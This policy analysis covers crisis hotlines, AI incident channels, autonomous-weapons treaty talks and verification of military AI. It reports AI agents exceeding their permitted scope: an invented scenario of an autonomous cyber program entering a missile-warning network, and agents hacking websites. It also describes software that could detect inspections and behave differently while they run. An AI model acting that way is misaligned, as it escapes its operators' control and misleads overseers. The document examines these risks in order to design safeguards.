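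The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports another explanation, from Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University. She argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. Junior officers have no freedom to improvise. If she is right, neither better equipment nor a friendlier minister would have helped in 2023.

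Beijing also breaks off talks to show displeasure. The last formal US–Chinese meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023, and China declined to hold another because of American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Beijing could cut off a crisis link too if it regards the link as one more dialogue. American and Chinese officials would do better to present it as safety equipment that both sides keep running during disputes.

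Contacts have improved since October 2025, when the two defence ministers, Pete Hegseth and Dong Jun, agreed in Malaysia to set up military channels. In late summer 2026, the Chinese commander responsible for the Taiwan area met the head of American forces in the Pacific, the first such meeting in two years. The crisis working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Chinese defence ministry counts this as the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Naval officers then spent three days in Shanghai reviewing the year's encounters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

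After the September summit, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Washington now appears to be the slower side. Kommersant, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing is keen but that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagree over how much the memorandum should cover. The disagreement matters for AI because experts quoted in the same report think the maritime talks suit accidental collisions but not a nuclear crisis. Neither government has announced a signing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

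### Proposals for AI incidents

The official AI channel came out of the same summit. Both governments published the commitment in almost identical words, which gives it firmer standing than the agreement on human involvement that Bessent described after Shenzhen. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". In November Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

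Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the term includes a stolen model, a break-in by an AI program or a market crash, and who will staff each end of the channel. Economic officials run the wider AI dialogue, so the channel may well connect their ministries. Those officials could reasonably handle a company's runaway AI agent, but not an incident involving a missile-warning radar.

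Tianjiao Jiang, the Fudan University scholar who wrote about China's role in the P5 process, proposed a military hotline. He and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution take part in a US-China Track 2 dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and they published their ideas shortly before the September summit. Jiang worries that a defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity and that the other side could mistake the response for an attack. A government could use the hotline to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Sisson would give only humans the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

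Neither government has publicly endorsed the military line. A commentator for China-US Focus, writing about the 2024 AI talks, had already called an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value" because earlier crisis channels had worked badly. That is a good objection to another telephone line, but a weaker one to a text link that duty officers use every week.

A hotline reserved for AI has a different weakness, because in the first minutes of an incident nobody may know whether AI was involved. The planned crisis memorandum could instead create a single military text link for all incidents, with a standard message for software that has acted without orders. China and the United States would also have to decide which of their officials should deal with each other. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, while in Washington responsibility is spread across the White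 House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies.

An incidents agreement for autonomous systems would aim to prevent such emergencies. Scharre and another American analyst, Michael Horowitz, proposed one in 2021, modelled on the 1972 agreement. Uncrewed ships and aircraft would keep away from crewed ones, avoid movements that look like an attack, and carry a signal that identifies them. Naval officers would review incidents every year.

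Scharre and Lamberth (2022) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that arms control works best when it draws simple, clear lines that armed forces can keep to in practice. Early limits on submarine warfare and bombing from the air failed partly because crews could not follow them in war. A rule that an uncrewed boat must not steer straight at a warship meets this standard because the warship's captain can see whether the boat obeys. A rule that the boat's software must be "under meaningful human control" does not meet it, since the captain cannot see whether that is true.

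Some of the 1972 rules would be hard to write into software. The phrase "well clear" doesn't specify a distance, because the drafters left that to the captain's judgment. Engineers would need either a number or a model that imitates good seamanship. If an opponent knew that the number was 500 metres, it could force an uncrewed boat off course just by approaching it. Drafters could address this by letting the boat hold its course and requiring the crewed ship to keep its distance too.

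The United States and China could start by adding an annex on uncrewed craft to their 2014 rules for military encounters. They added one on air encounters in 2015, and could add this one at an annual review without a new agreement. An annex on uncrewed craft could not cover cyber tools, because nobody can see them approach or order them to change course.

The five recognised nuclear powers form ten pairs, and Shah notes that not every pair has an equivalent of the American and Russian centres. He wants the five to work towards secure links between all their national authorities, starting with a map of their existing channels, shared advice on maintaining them, and backup routes. He also suggests exploring a platform shared by all five. A shared platform seems less promising for this kind of accident, because if an American program entered a Chinese network, Washington would hesitate to admit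 it where Moscow could read the message. The five could instead agree on one message format for use over separate links, which would be similar work to writing the glossary they have already produced.

At the Shenzhen summit, Xi called for open communication channels and mechanisms to manage crises among the three largest nuclear powers, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The joint declaration contains no steps for doing this.

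### An intruder in a warning network

Suppose an American military unit is using an autonomous program to map the computers of a Chinese telecommunications supplier. Its operators have authorised it to explore only that company's network. The case and its times are invented.

| Minute | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program finds a stored password and uses it to enter a maintenance server | Nobody notices |
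| 2 | It copies itself to a computer in a missile-warning network | Defensive software detects an unknown connection |
| 4 | Nobody is watching this step | The software isolates several machines, and one radar's data stop arriving |
| 7 | Nobody has noticed | Warning officers report an intruder and a missing radar together |
| 12 | An operator sees an address outside the authorised list and orders the program to stop | Commanders ask whether an attack is starting |
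| 25 | Analysts work out what the network is for | Some missile units go on higher alert |
| 30 | The unit's commander asks Washington for permission to tell Beijing | Leaders assemble |
| 90 | Officials approve a message | Leaders have discussed their response for an hour |

China's own software cut off the radar data, but Chinese officers cannot yet be sure of that. They see an intruder and lose radar data at the same time, as they would expect at the start of a surprise attack. The Americans may see the Chinese missile units moving before they understand what their own program has done.

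A useful message would be short:

*At 03:02 Beijing time, a program belonging to our armed forces entered one of your military networks without orders. We have told it to stop. We are not attacking you, and we have not raised the alert level of our nuclear forces. A fingerprint of the program and the addresses it used follow. We do not yet know the cause. We will write again by 03:45.*

The fingerprint is a code calculated from the program's file. Chinese defenders could use it to search for copies of the program. The sentence about alert levels would become false within minutes if American commanders reacted to the Chinese missile movements by raising their own alert, and Beijing would then doubt the rest of the message. The United States therefore has to either order those commanders not to raise their alert or leave the sentence out.

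American officials would have strong reasons to delay, because they would be admitting to a military cyber operation and the fingerprint would help China detect the program elsewhere. Only the most senior officials could approve that disclosure today. The president or the defence secretary could ask for a call, but Beijing would have to accept it. If the program had entered a Russian network, the State Department's watch officer could send the text almost at once, but would still need approval to do so.

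One remedy is to split the message in two. The general on duty in the national command centre could have standing permission to send a holding notice saying only that something has happened in one of the other side's networks, that nobody ordered it, and that more will follow. In this case the notice could go out at minute 15, before the analysts had identified the network. Senior officials would then approve a second message with the details. The general would occasionally send a notice about something trivial, but this would do little harm if both sides expected it.

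### What Beijing could believe

Chinese engineers could check whether the program had stopped and whether the fingerprint matched, and satellites might confirm that American forces were quiet. But the engineers could not verify that nobody had ordered the intrusion, and an attacker who wanted another hour would make the same claim.

How far the message should reassure Beijing depends on how much likelier Washington would be to send it after an accident than during an attack:

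odds of an attack after the message = odds before × (chance of the message in an attack ÷ chance of the message in an accident)

Suppose Chinese leaders initially think an attack and an accident are equally likely. If the United States would send a message in 80 per cent of accidents and 20 per cent of attacks, receiving it lowers the probability of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. A fingerprint that ruins a valuable weapon is the part of the message American officials would most want to delete, but it is also the most convincing part, because few attackers would send it. If the United States would send a message with the fingerprint in only 5 per cent of attacks, and still in 80 per cent of accidents, the probability of an attack falls to about 6 per cent.

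The same arithmetic shows a drawback of a trusted hotline. On the first set of figures, the probability of an attack rises from 50 to 80 per cent if no message arrives. Once governments expect a prompt explanation after every accident, they will take silence as evidence of an attack, even when the other side's operators haven't noticed what their program did.

Real leaders also make such judgments with old suspicions in mind. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war over Kosovo. Washington apologised and blamed an error in locating the intended target. President Jiang Zemin refused for days to take President Clinton's call, and China never fully accepted the explanation. An explanation that blamed software would probably be harder to believe than one that blamed a mistaken address.

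### Who notices first

A government can't use a hotline to explain an incident it doesn't know about. The American operators in the invented case took 12 minutes to notice, and real operators might take longer. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if a similar incident involved sensitive infrastructure. A private company might be the first to know, and would have to tell its own government before that government could warn the other.

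A government may not warn others about an accident even when it knows one has happened. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan a few minutes later. The crew knew at once that a missile had launched, and the two countries had military hotlines. India is not known to have used them to warn Pakistan, and it acknowledged the accident publicly only two days later. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate.

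The 1971 agreement suggests getting around both problems by having the victim write first. As soon as Chinese officers saw the intruding program, at about minute 7, they could send a standard query asking whether it was American. The Americans would then start looking five minutes earlier. The query would reveal that China had detected the intrusion, which intelligence officers usually prefer to hide, but in a warning network, reducing the danger of misreading seems worth that loss.

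Operators can also make their tools easier to stop. A program could include a list of permitted networks, raise an alarm when it left them, and keep a record that investigators could trust. Operators can take these precautions without an agreement. The precautions would not have helped if the program had misidentified the warning computer as part of a permitted network.

### Getting a message received

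The calls that failed in 1999 and 2023 were requests for a conversation, and accepting one was a political act, but a duty officer can receive a text message without accepting anything. If Freeman is right that Chinese leaders are slow to form a response, they could read the American explanation while they were still arguing about what to say. Chinese officers would need permission for just one automatic reply, confirming that the message had arrived and that someone had passed it to their superiors.

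Drills would strengthen this habit. OSCE staff already test their network of cyber contacts, and Washington and Beijing could do the same by sending harmless messages every week at unexpected hours. Launch notices would provide real traffic if China agreed to send them regularly. A refusal to reply during a crisis would then stand out from hundreds of ordinary replies, although Beijing might still refuse to show anger.

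### Proving who sent it

Voice has become a poor way to prove identity. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to several foreign ministers. Such deception doesn't require AI. According to Pakistani press reports, during the Mumbai attacks of November 2008 a caller posing as India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. Shah warns that AI weakens confidence in the authenticity of information and in the platforms that carry it.

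Text over a dedicated link is easier to authenticate than voice or video. The two governments can exchange secret keys in person beforehand, and equipment at each end can reject any message that lacks the right code. A leader who preferred to talk could read out a one-time phrase sent over the text link a minute earlier, so an impostor would need more than a convincing face or voice.

The code proves which terminal sent a message, but not that the person using it had permission or told the truth. The incident may also give officers reason to distrust the link. Chinese officers who had just found an intruder in their warning network would reasonably wonder whether the intruder had reached their communications too. They would need a separate route, such as the embassy or another ministry, to confirm the message. That check could easily take half an hour, so officers should practise it too.

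### Minutes against milliseconds

No message could have arrived before China's defensive software acted at minute 4. If that software had struck back at American computers and American software had retaliated, the exchange could have gone through several rounds before anyone read a message. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that heavy reliance on AI in military decisions leaves less room for timely diplomacy.

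A hotline can only influence decisions that people still make, so governments that want one to work for AI incidents have to limit what their machines can do before a message arrives. Sisson's rule on cyberattacks would help. A compatible rule for defensive software would let the software isolate machines on its own side, but require an officer's approval before it attacked computers in the other country.

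An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. Leaders who feared that one was on its way would have less time than that to decide how to respond, so a notice at minute 15 might still help them, but a notice at minute 90 would be too late. Most of the delay in the invented case was in Washington, where officials took 60 minutes to approve a message after the unit's commander asked for permission. The United States could time its own officials in an exercise and shorten that delay without China's agreement.

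## What a new agreement would add, and how negotiations have gone

A hotline lets a government explain what its software has done, but the government remains free to build and use that software. A treaty could limit that freedom, and most governments say they want one for autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counts 130 countries in favour of a legally binding text and about a dozen against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, according to Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*.

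### What the old forums cannot provide

A treaty can prohibit a weapon outright. Parties to the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines have destroyed more than 55 million of them, which exchanging information about minefields would not have achieved.

A treaty can also outlast the government that signed it. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024 and against the next one in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) says the change of administration was probably one of the reasons. A new administration can drop a voluntary measure just as quickly, but leaving a treaty takes longer. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland still withdrew from the mine convention in 2025 and 2026 because they feared a Russian attack. Each had to explain its reasons and wait six months, which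 gave other governments some warning.

A new agreement could include the states most relevant to its subject. The P5 process does not include India or Pakistan, and the OSCE does not include China. A treaty on AI in nuclear command systems could be open to all nine nuclear-armed states without settling their status under the NPT, though none of them could be forced to join.

A treaty can also create an organisation with its own staff. The organisation that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention employs several hundred people and sends inspectors into private chemical plants. In 2023 it confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Members of the Hague Code, by comparison, rely on a website run by Austria's foreign ministry.

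### Why supporters want binding rules

The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its concern is that once an autonomous weapon is searching for targets by itself, the person who activated it may not know which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The law of war requires people to tell civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, which a commander can hardly do for an attack whose time and place are unknown.

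UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments in November 2026 that letting machines kill on their own would mean "crossing a moral red line" (IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*). He and the president of the Red Cross had jointly appealed for new law in October 2023, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2023). The UN human rights office also worries that criminals and armed groups will get these weapons if nobody bans them.

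Austria and New Zealand favour a treaty for practical reasons. Austria told other delegations in September 2026 that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. New Zealand wanted a framework that would last.

Opponents answer that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Nobody in Geneva disputes this, but states disagree about what the law requires. Austria, Pakistan and the Red Cross hold that it implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States regards these as useful ways of complying with the law but not as legal duties in themselves, Bruun and colleagues report. A treaty would mostly spell out existing duties if Austria is right, but under the US reading it would create a new obligation, which gives the states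 that expect to field these weapons more reason to resist it. Russia goes further and says that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians.

This case for a treaty is mainly about protecting people in war, and only partly about preventing unintended wars. A ban on weapons that target people would still let a state fly hundreds of autonomous anti-radar drones along a neighbour's border. A rule requiring predictable behaviour would serve both purposes, since a predictable drone is safer for civilians and less likely to cross a border by mistake.

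### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980. Its 128 parties add protocols for particular weapons, such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They could therefore negotiate a new treaty on autonomous weapons in this existing forum, and its mandate already allows for that. But the mandate does not cover nuclear weapons, and the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as any OSCE member can.

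The parties agreed to take up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of government experts has led the work since 2017. In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so the experts could draft the contents of an agreement without saying whether it would be legally binding. They had 30 days of formal meetings over three years.

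Delegations spent much of that time on the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most other delegations thought it would exempt weapons that only wound people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Others argued that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that listing all three steps would leave some weapons outside the definition.

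On 4 September 2026 the experts adopted a report by consensus. It contains a working definition, a requirement of "control and human judgment", measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained this on the record on the last day. He said that if officers choose a particular enemy formation as the target, they have picked the group themselves, but if they send a weapon to look for a class of targets, such as any tank in an area, and it decides which ones to attack, it falls within the definition.

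This is more than the OSCE achieved with its glossary of cyber terms, and the other forums could use the same definition. A P5 working group, for instance, could start from wording that China, Russia and the United States have already accepted. However, the definition covers only weapons, so it would not help with software that reads warning data or advises a commander.

Negotiators again had to drop provisions to reach agreement. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil listed what had been removed, including the need for autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable, and for people to be able to trace the weapons' actions. These provisions would have been the most useful for preventing accidental escalation. Türkiye joined the consensus only on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require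 anyone to share source code or training data.

The experts left the next step to a review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. Diplomats had to cancel some formal meetings, and they argued over a handful of words until after four on Saturday morning, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*.

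Governments had arrived with different plans. The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. The United States wanted five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. Britain, France and Germany suggested negotiating a text and deciding later whether to make it binding (The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a rule book.

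The parties agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years and recommend its legal form. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Campaigners saw the agreement only as a delay. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador as saying, "Diplomats are very slow."

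The new mandate looks closest to the British, French and German plan, but uses the president's timetable. It commits the parties to producing a text, whereas under the previous mandate they only had to produce elements of one. But any party can still block the text in 2028, and nothing in the mandate makes the United States or Russia more likely to accept a binding text.

### The four powers' positions

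| State | Position on a binding treaty | What it wants instead, or first | General Assembly resolution of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Opposed | Non-binding guidelines; voluntary exchanges on national practice | Against |
| Russia | Opposed | Further discussion by the Geneva experts | Against |
| China | Uncommitted in the September talks | Rules developed by consensus under the convention | Abstained |
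| India | Not ready for one | More time for the experts; exchanges of good practice | Neither against nor abstaining |

In 2025 Russia told the OSCE that military AI belonged with the experts in Geneva, and the Russian Federation (2025) called those experts the best forum for discussing military AI in general. In Geneva, its delegates have said that they see no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. They then held up the agenda. This behavior is largely consistent with wanting to discuss military AI without ever accepting binding rules.

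China's position is less clear. For several years it has said that it could support a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines these as weapons that, among other things, nobody can switch off once activated. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would barely constrain China. India opposed the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 but has since softened its position. It still warns against stigmatising new technology and points out that states face different security conditions.

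The American and Indian suggestions for the next round of talks deserve more attention than they have received. The United States proposed that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons, and called this a confidence-building measure that would be useful on its own. India asked for much the same. Both could share this information while still resisting a treaty, and China and Russia already take part in the same talks.

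### Going around the veto

The General Assembly decides by vote, so no single government can block a resolution. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. A second led to two days of talks in New York in May 2025, attended by 96 states. States could discuss policing and the spread of these weapons to armed groups there, subjects that fit poorly in the Geneva talks. The third passed in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 states in committee backed a further text that the Red Cross describes as a call to negotiate.

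Those majorities could in principle adopt a treaty. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days. China joined in 2020. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia has not joined. Governments could also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as the founders of the mine and cluster munitions treaties did.

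Support for negotiating is weaker than the votes suggest. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate from the experts' text, including 66 parties to the convention, barely half of the total. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them to another forum. Singapore argued that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons stayed out.

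The mine treaty faced the same objection, but it made mines disreputable even among some states that never joined. The United States kept most of its mines in storage for years, but sent some to Ukraine in 2024. Disapproval may be enough to reduce the use of a weapon, but it helps much less in a crisis between two nuclear powers, where each needs a commitment from the other.

The UN is at an earlier stage on military AI more broadly. When Guterres asked governments for their views, 31 replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before. His June 2025 report recommended a dedicated process for military AI and encouraged states to develop confidence-building measures in their own regions. Guterres is the best-known advocate of a treaty, but he evidently does not see one as a substitute for such measures. The Assembly then decided to hold three days of informal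 exchanges in Geneva in 2026.

### Declarations and summits

A new political commitment would avoid both vetoes and parliamentary ratification. The United States tried this in 2023 with its declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Endorsing states agree to carry out legal reviews, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, train operators, test systems throughout their time in service, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China, Russia and India had not.

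A defence ministry can use the declaration as a checklist, but the declaration sets up no inspections, and a state's endorsement does not show how its forces behave. The first draft, from February 2023, repeated the Western pledge of human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions. That pledge was gone when the United States opened the text for endorsement in November. Apparently, even friendly states found a voluntary text easier to agree on without the nuclear clause.

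The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, some 60 governments supported a modest "call to action", including the United States and China. China did not endorse the text from the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña in February 2026, after a delay from September 2025. Only 35 of the 85 governments attending signed the summit's 20 principles, and the United States and China both refused.

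The signatories, who included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and supported clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing. They also supported sharing information about national oversight where security allowed. These commitments are not demanding, and delegates told reporters that strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitate, so the low number of signatories may have had more to do with politics than with AI. Still, the summits have lost their two most important signatories one after the other, and reviving the summit texts would be quicker than pursuing a treaty only if both countries wanted them.

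### What inspectors could check

Arms control inspectors have usually relied on measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with military AI, where no instrument can detect whether a model will do something harmful. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all their colleagues would accept, let alone a rival government.

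Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, add that private companies lead AI development, that the technology changes faster than diplomats can negotiate, and that AI needs far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons. The last point applies more to using AI than to creating it. Satellites can see the huge data centres where companies train the largest models, but software that recognises a tank can run on a small chip inside a drone.

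Outsiders already have trouble establishing whether drones have attacked targets without human approval. Campaigners say this has happened in a few conflicts, and some experts say there is no evidence of it. Both groups look at the same wrecks and videos, which seldom show whether somebody approved the strike.

Several kinds of check could still provide partial evidence. Two of them concern wiring and suit promises about nuclear launch.

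A state could promise to keep AI software physically separate from its missile launch equipment, with no cable or radio link between them, and to require a physical act by two officers for each launch. Inspectors could trace the wiring at a silo. New START offers a precedent for protecting secrets during such a visit, because its inspectors counted warheads under covers that hid their design. Inspectors could confirm only that the software could not launch that missile on that day. They would not learn what happens at other sites, and no navy would let them trace cables through a submarine on patrol. Separation also would not stop officers from launching a missile because the software reported an attack.

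A one-way data link is a more limited version of the same idea. In a typical design, a light source at one end of an optical fibre faces a sensor at the other, with no hardware to send anything back. Radar data could flow into an AI system that had no means of altering the radar. The device is simple enough for a visiting engineer to open and understand, which makes it one of the better candidates for joint inspection. But the engineer could not rule out a second connection elsewhere in the building. The system must also output its conclusions to be useful, so a false warning could still reach a leader's screen.

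Test records would show how the software behaves, which the wiring does not. A government could show when it tested a system, under what conditions and how often it failed. It could give the other side a digital fingerprint of each record on the day of the test and produce the full record if asked. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had changed the record since, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the government had registered its worst tests. If the records were detailed enough to be convincing, an enemy could also learn from them which weather or jamming defeats the system.

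Demonstrations are vivid but prove less than they seem to. If a drone strays once in every 1,000 flights, visitors who watch 20 flights have a 98 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The host might also have prepared the software for the occasion. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted. A demonstration can usefully show that a drone is able to turn back when it loses contact with its operator, but a neighbouring country would need evidence from ordinary service to believe that it always does.

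All of this leaves open whether the tested software is the software in use. Inspectors could compare fingerprints on a random sample of weapons. Suppose a state has loaded forbidden software on 100 of its 1,000 drones, and inspectors check 20. Their chance of finding at least one is about

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

But software is so easy to swap that the army could restore the approved version before the inspectors arrived and reload the forbidden one after they left.

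A drone could also be programmed to report the right fingerprint whatever software it was running. Inspectors would therefore have to read its memory directly, which would let them copy the program. Engineers who work on warhead inspection have designed equipment that examines a secret object and shows only a pass or a fail. A similar device might work for software if both sides helped build it. Even then, a pass would mean only that the drone carried the declared program, and the inspectors would still have to be told what that program did.

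### Whether a treaty would be easier to verify

Ratifying a treaty does not make a drone's memory easier to read. Political commitments can include inspections, as the Vienna Document does, and a treaty can omit them.

A treaty's legal force does help inspectors gain access. Companies build much of the software, and a minister's promise at a summit does not give a defence ministry the power to open a private laboratory to foreign inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention solved this by requiring its parties to pass national laws that let its inspectors enter private plants. A treaty on military AI could do the same. It could also fund a permanent laboratory to develop the pass-or-fail device, which a forum that meets once a year is unlikely to do.

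A treaty would also be harder to verify because it would probably commit governments to more. Everyone can see whether a government has explained its drone exercises as agreed, but other governments cannot see whether it has kept a promise never to field a certain kind of software. American senators would want to know how anyone could check that before they voted to give up a weapon.

Unverified treaties have sometimes worked. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have largely kept to it. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has none either, and the Soviet Union joined it while running an enormous secret weapons programme. Armies gave up little under the laser ban, since they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, while Soviet leaders believed that germ weapons might give them a decisive advantage. By the same reasoning, a treaty against fully automatic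 nuclear launch might hold without inspectors, because few leaders want to hand that decision to a machine. A ban on drones that choose their own targets would be much harder to maintain. An enemy can stop a human-operated drone by jamming its radio link, so an army that secretly kept autonomous drones would have an advantage on the first day of a war.

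## The argument for extending existing forums, premise by premise

Thirteen years of talks in Geneva have made waiting for a treaty look like a poor plan, but that does not make the older forums a good one. The argument for extending them to military AI needs five premises:

1. The risks will not wait for a treaty.
2. The states that matter already sit in the existing forums.
3. Political commitments change what governments do enough to be worth having.
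4. The forums can take on the subject without harm to their present work.
5. Extending them does not crowd out a later treaty.

Someone who worried that extending existing forums would make a later treaty less likely could still think extension was the best option available. But there would be little reason to support extension if political commitments were worthless, because most of what these forums could add would be politically binding at best.

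### How long agreements take

In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union both included a direct link between leaders in disarmament drafts, but neither acted on the idea. The Cuban missile crisis followed in October, and the United States formally proposed a hotline in December. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963, and the teleprinter link was working by the end of August, less than nine months after the proposal.

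The Stockholm measures of 1986 took about nine years from proposal to first inspection. France proposed a European disarmament conference in 1978, governments argued over its mandate until 1983, and delegates negotiated from January 1984 to September 1986. American officers carried out the first inspection, near Minsk, in August 1987. The Hague Code took about three years from the first discussions to its adoption in 2002, though the United States did not agree to announce most of its launches through it until 2010.

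New START took only two years from the opening of talks in April 2009 to the first inspections. The nuclear test ban has taken far longer. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing in 1954, but governments didn't finish a treaty until 1996. It is still not in force because nine states, including China, Russia and the United States, have yet to ratify it, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball 2026).

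Legal form explains little of this. The legally binding hotline memorandum led to a working link within months, while the politically binding Stockholm measures took years. The hotline involved only two governments, used existing equipment and did not need a US Senate vote. New START's negotiators could reuse inspection rules from the first START treaty, which had taken from 1982 to December 1994 to negotiate and bring into force.

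Governments can move faster still if they don't negotiate at all. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) examines three cases in which one state acted first and alone. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons and take others off its ships. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, responded with similar pledges on 5 October.

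Much of the delay with treaties comes after signing. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that a treaty's design explains very little about whether its signatories ratify it. If anything, treaties with more verification had slightly fewer states that signed and then stalled. The finding is tentative because the team worked over two days and measured intrusiveness only by counting verification mechanisms. They suspect that domestic politics decides ratification, which fits the US Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. If so, diplomats would save little time by leaving inspections out of an AI treaty.

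The nearest prospect for a binding text is the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where governments are due to have a draft by late 2028. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols take effect six months after twenty states accept them. The protocols on blinding lasers and unexploded munitions each took effect about three years after adoption. If states adopted a protocol on autonomous weapons in late 2028 and accepted it at the same pace, it would bind its first parties in roughly 2031. It would not cover nuclear command systems.

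Armed forces already use AI in war, so action in 2031 would come late, and the premise about urgency holds. But an existing forum wouldn't necessarily be quicker. OSCE members took four years to allow cyber messages on a network they already owned. Measures start quickly when they involve few governments and require little of them, as would be true of a more detailed launch notice or a text link between two capitals.

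### Who is in the room

No single forum includes all the states that matter. Of the multilateral forums, China belongs only to the P5 process and India only to the Hague Code, while Israel, North Korea and Pakistan belong to none. Membership also does not guarantee participation. Russia, for example, has stayed in the OSCE but abandoned the Vienna Document.

Supporters can answer that a crisis usually starts between two governments, which need only a channel to each other. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, but only a handful are at serious risk of war. The United States and Russia have several working channels. India and Pakistan have hotlines and their own missile notices, and the United States and China have the P5 process and a set of military links that Beijing sometimes ignores. North Korea is the clearest gap. It stopped answering South Korea's hotline calls in April 2023,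 and no extension of the P5 process or the Vienna Document would reach it.

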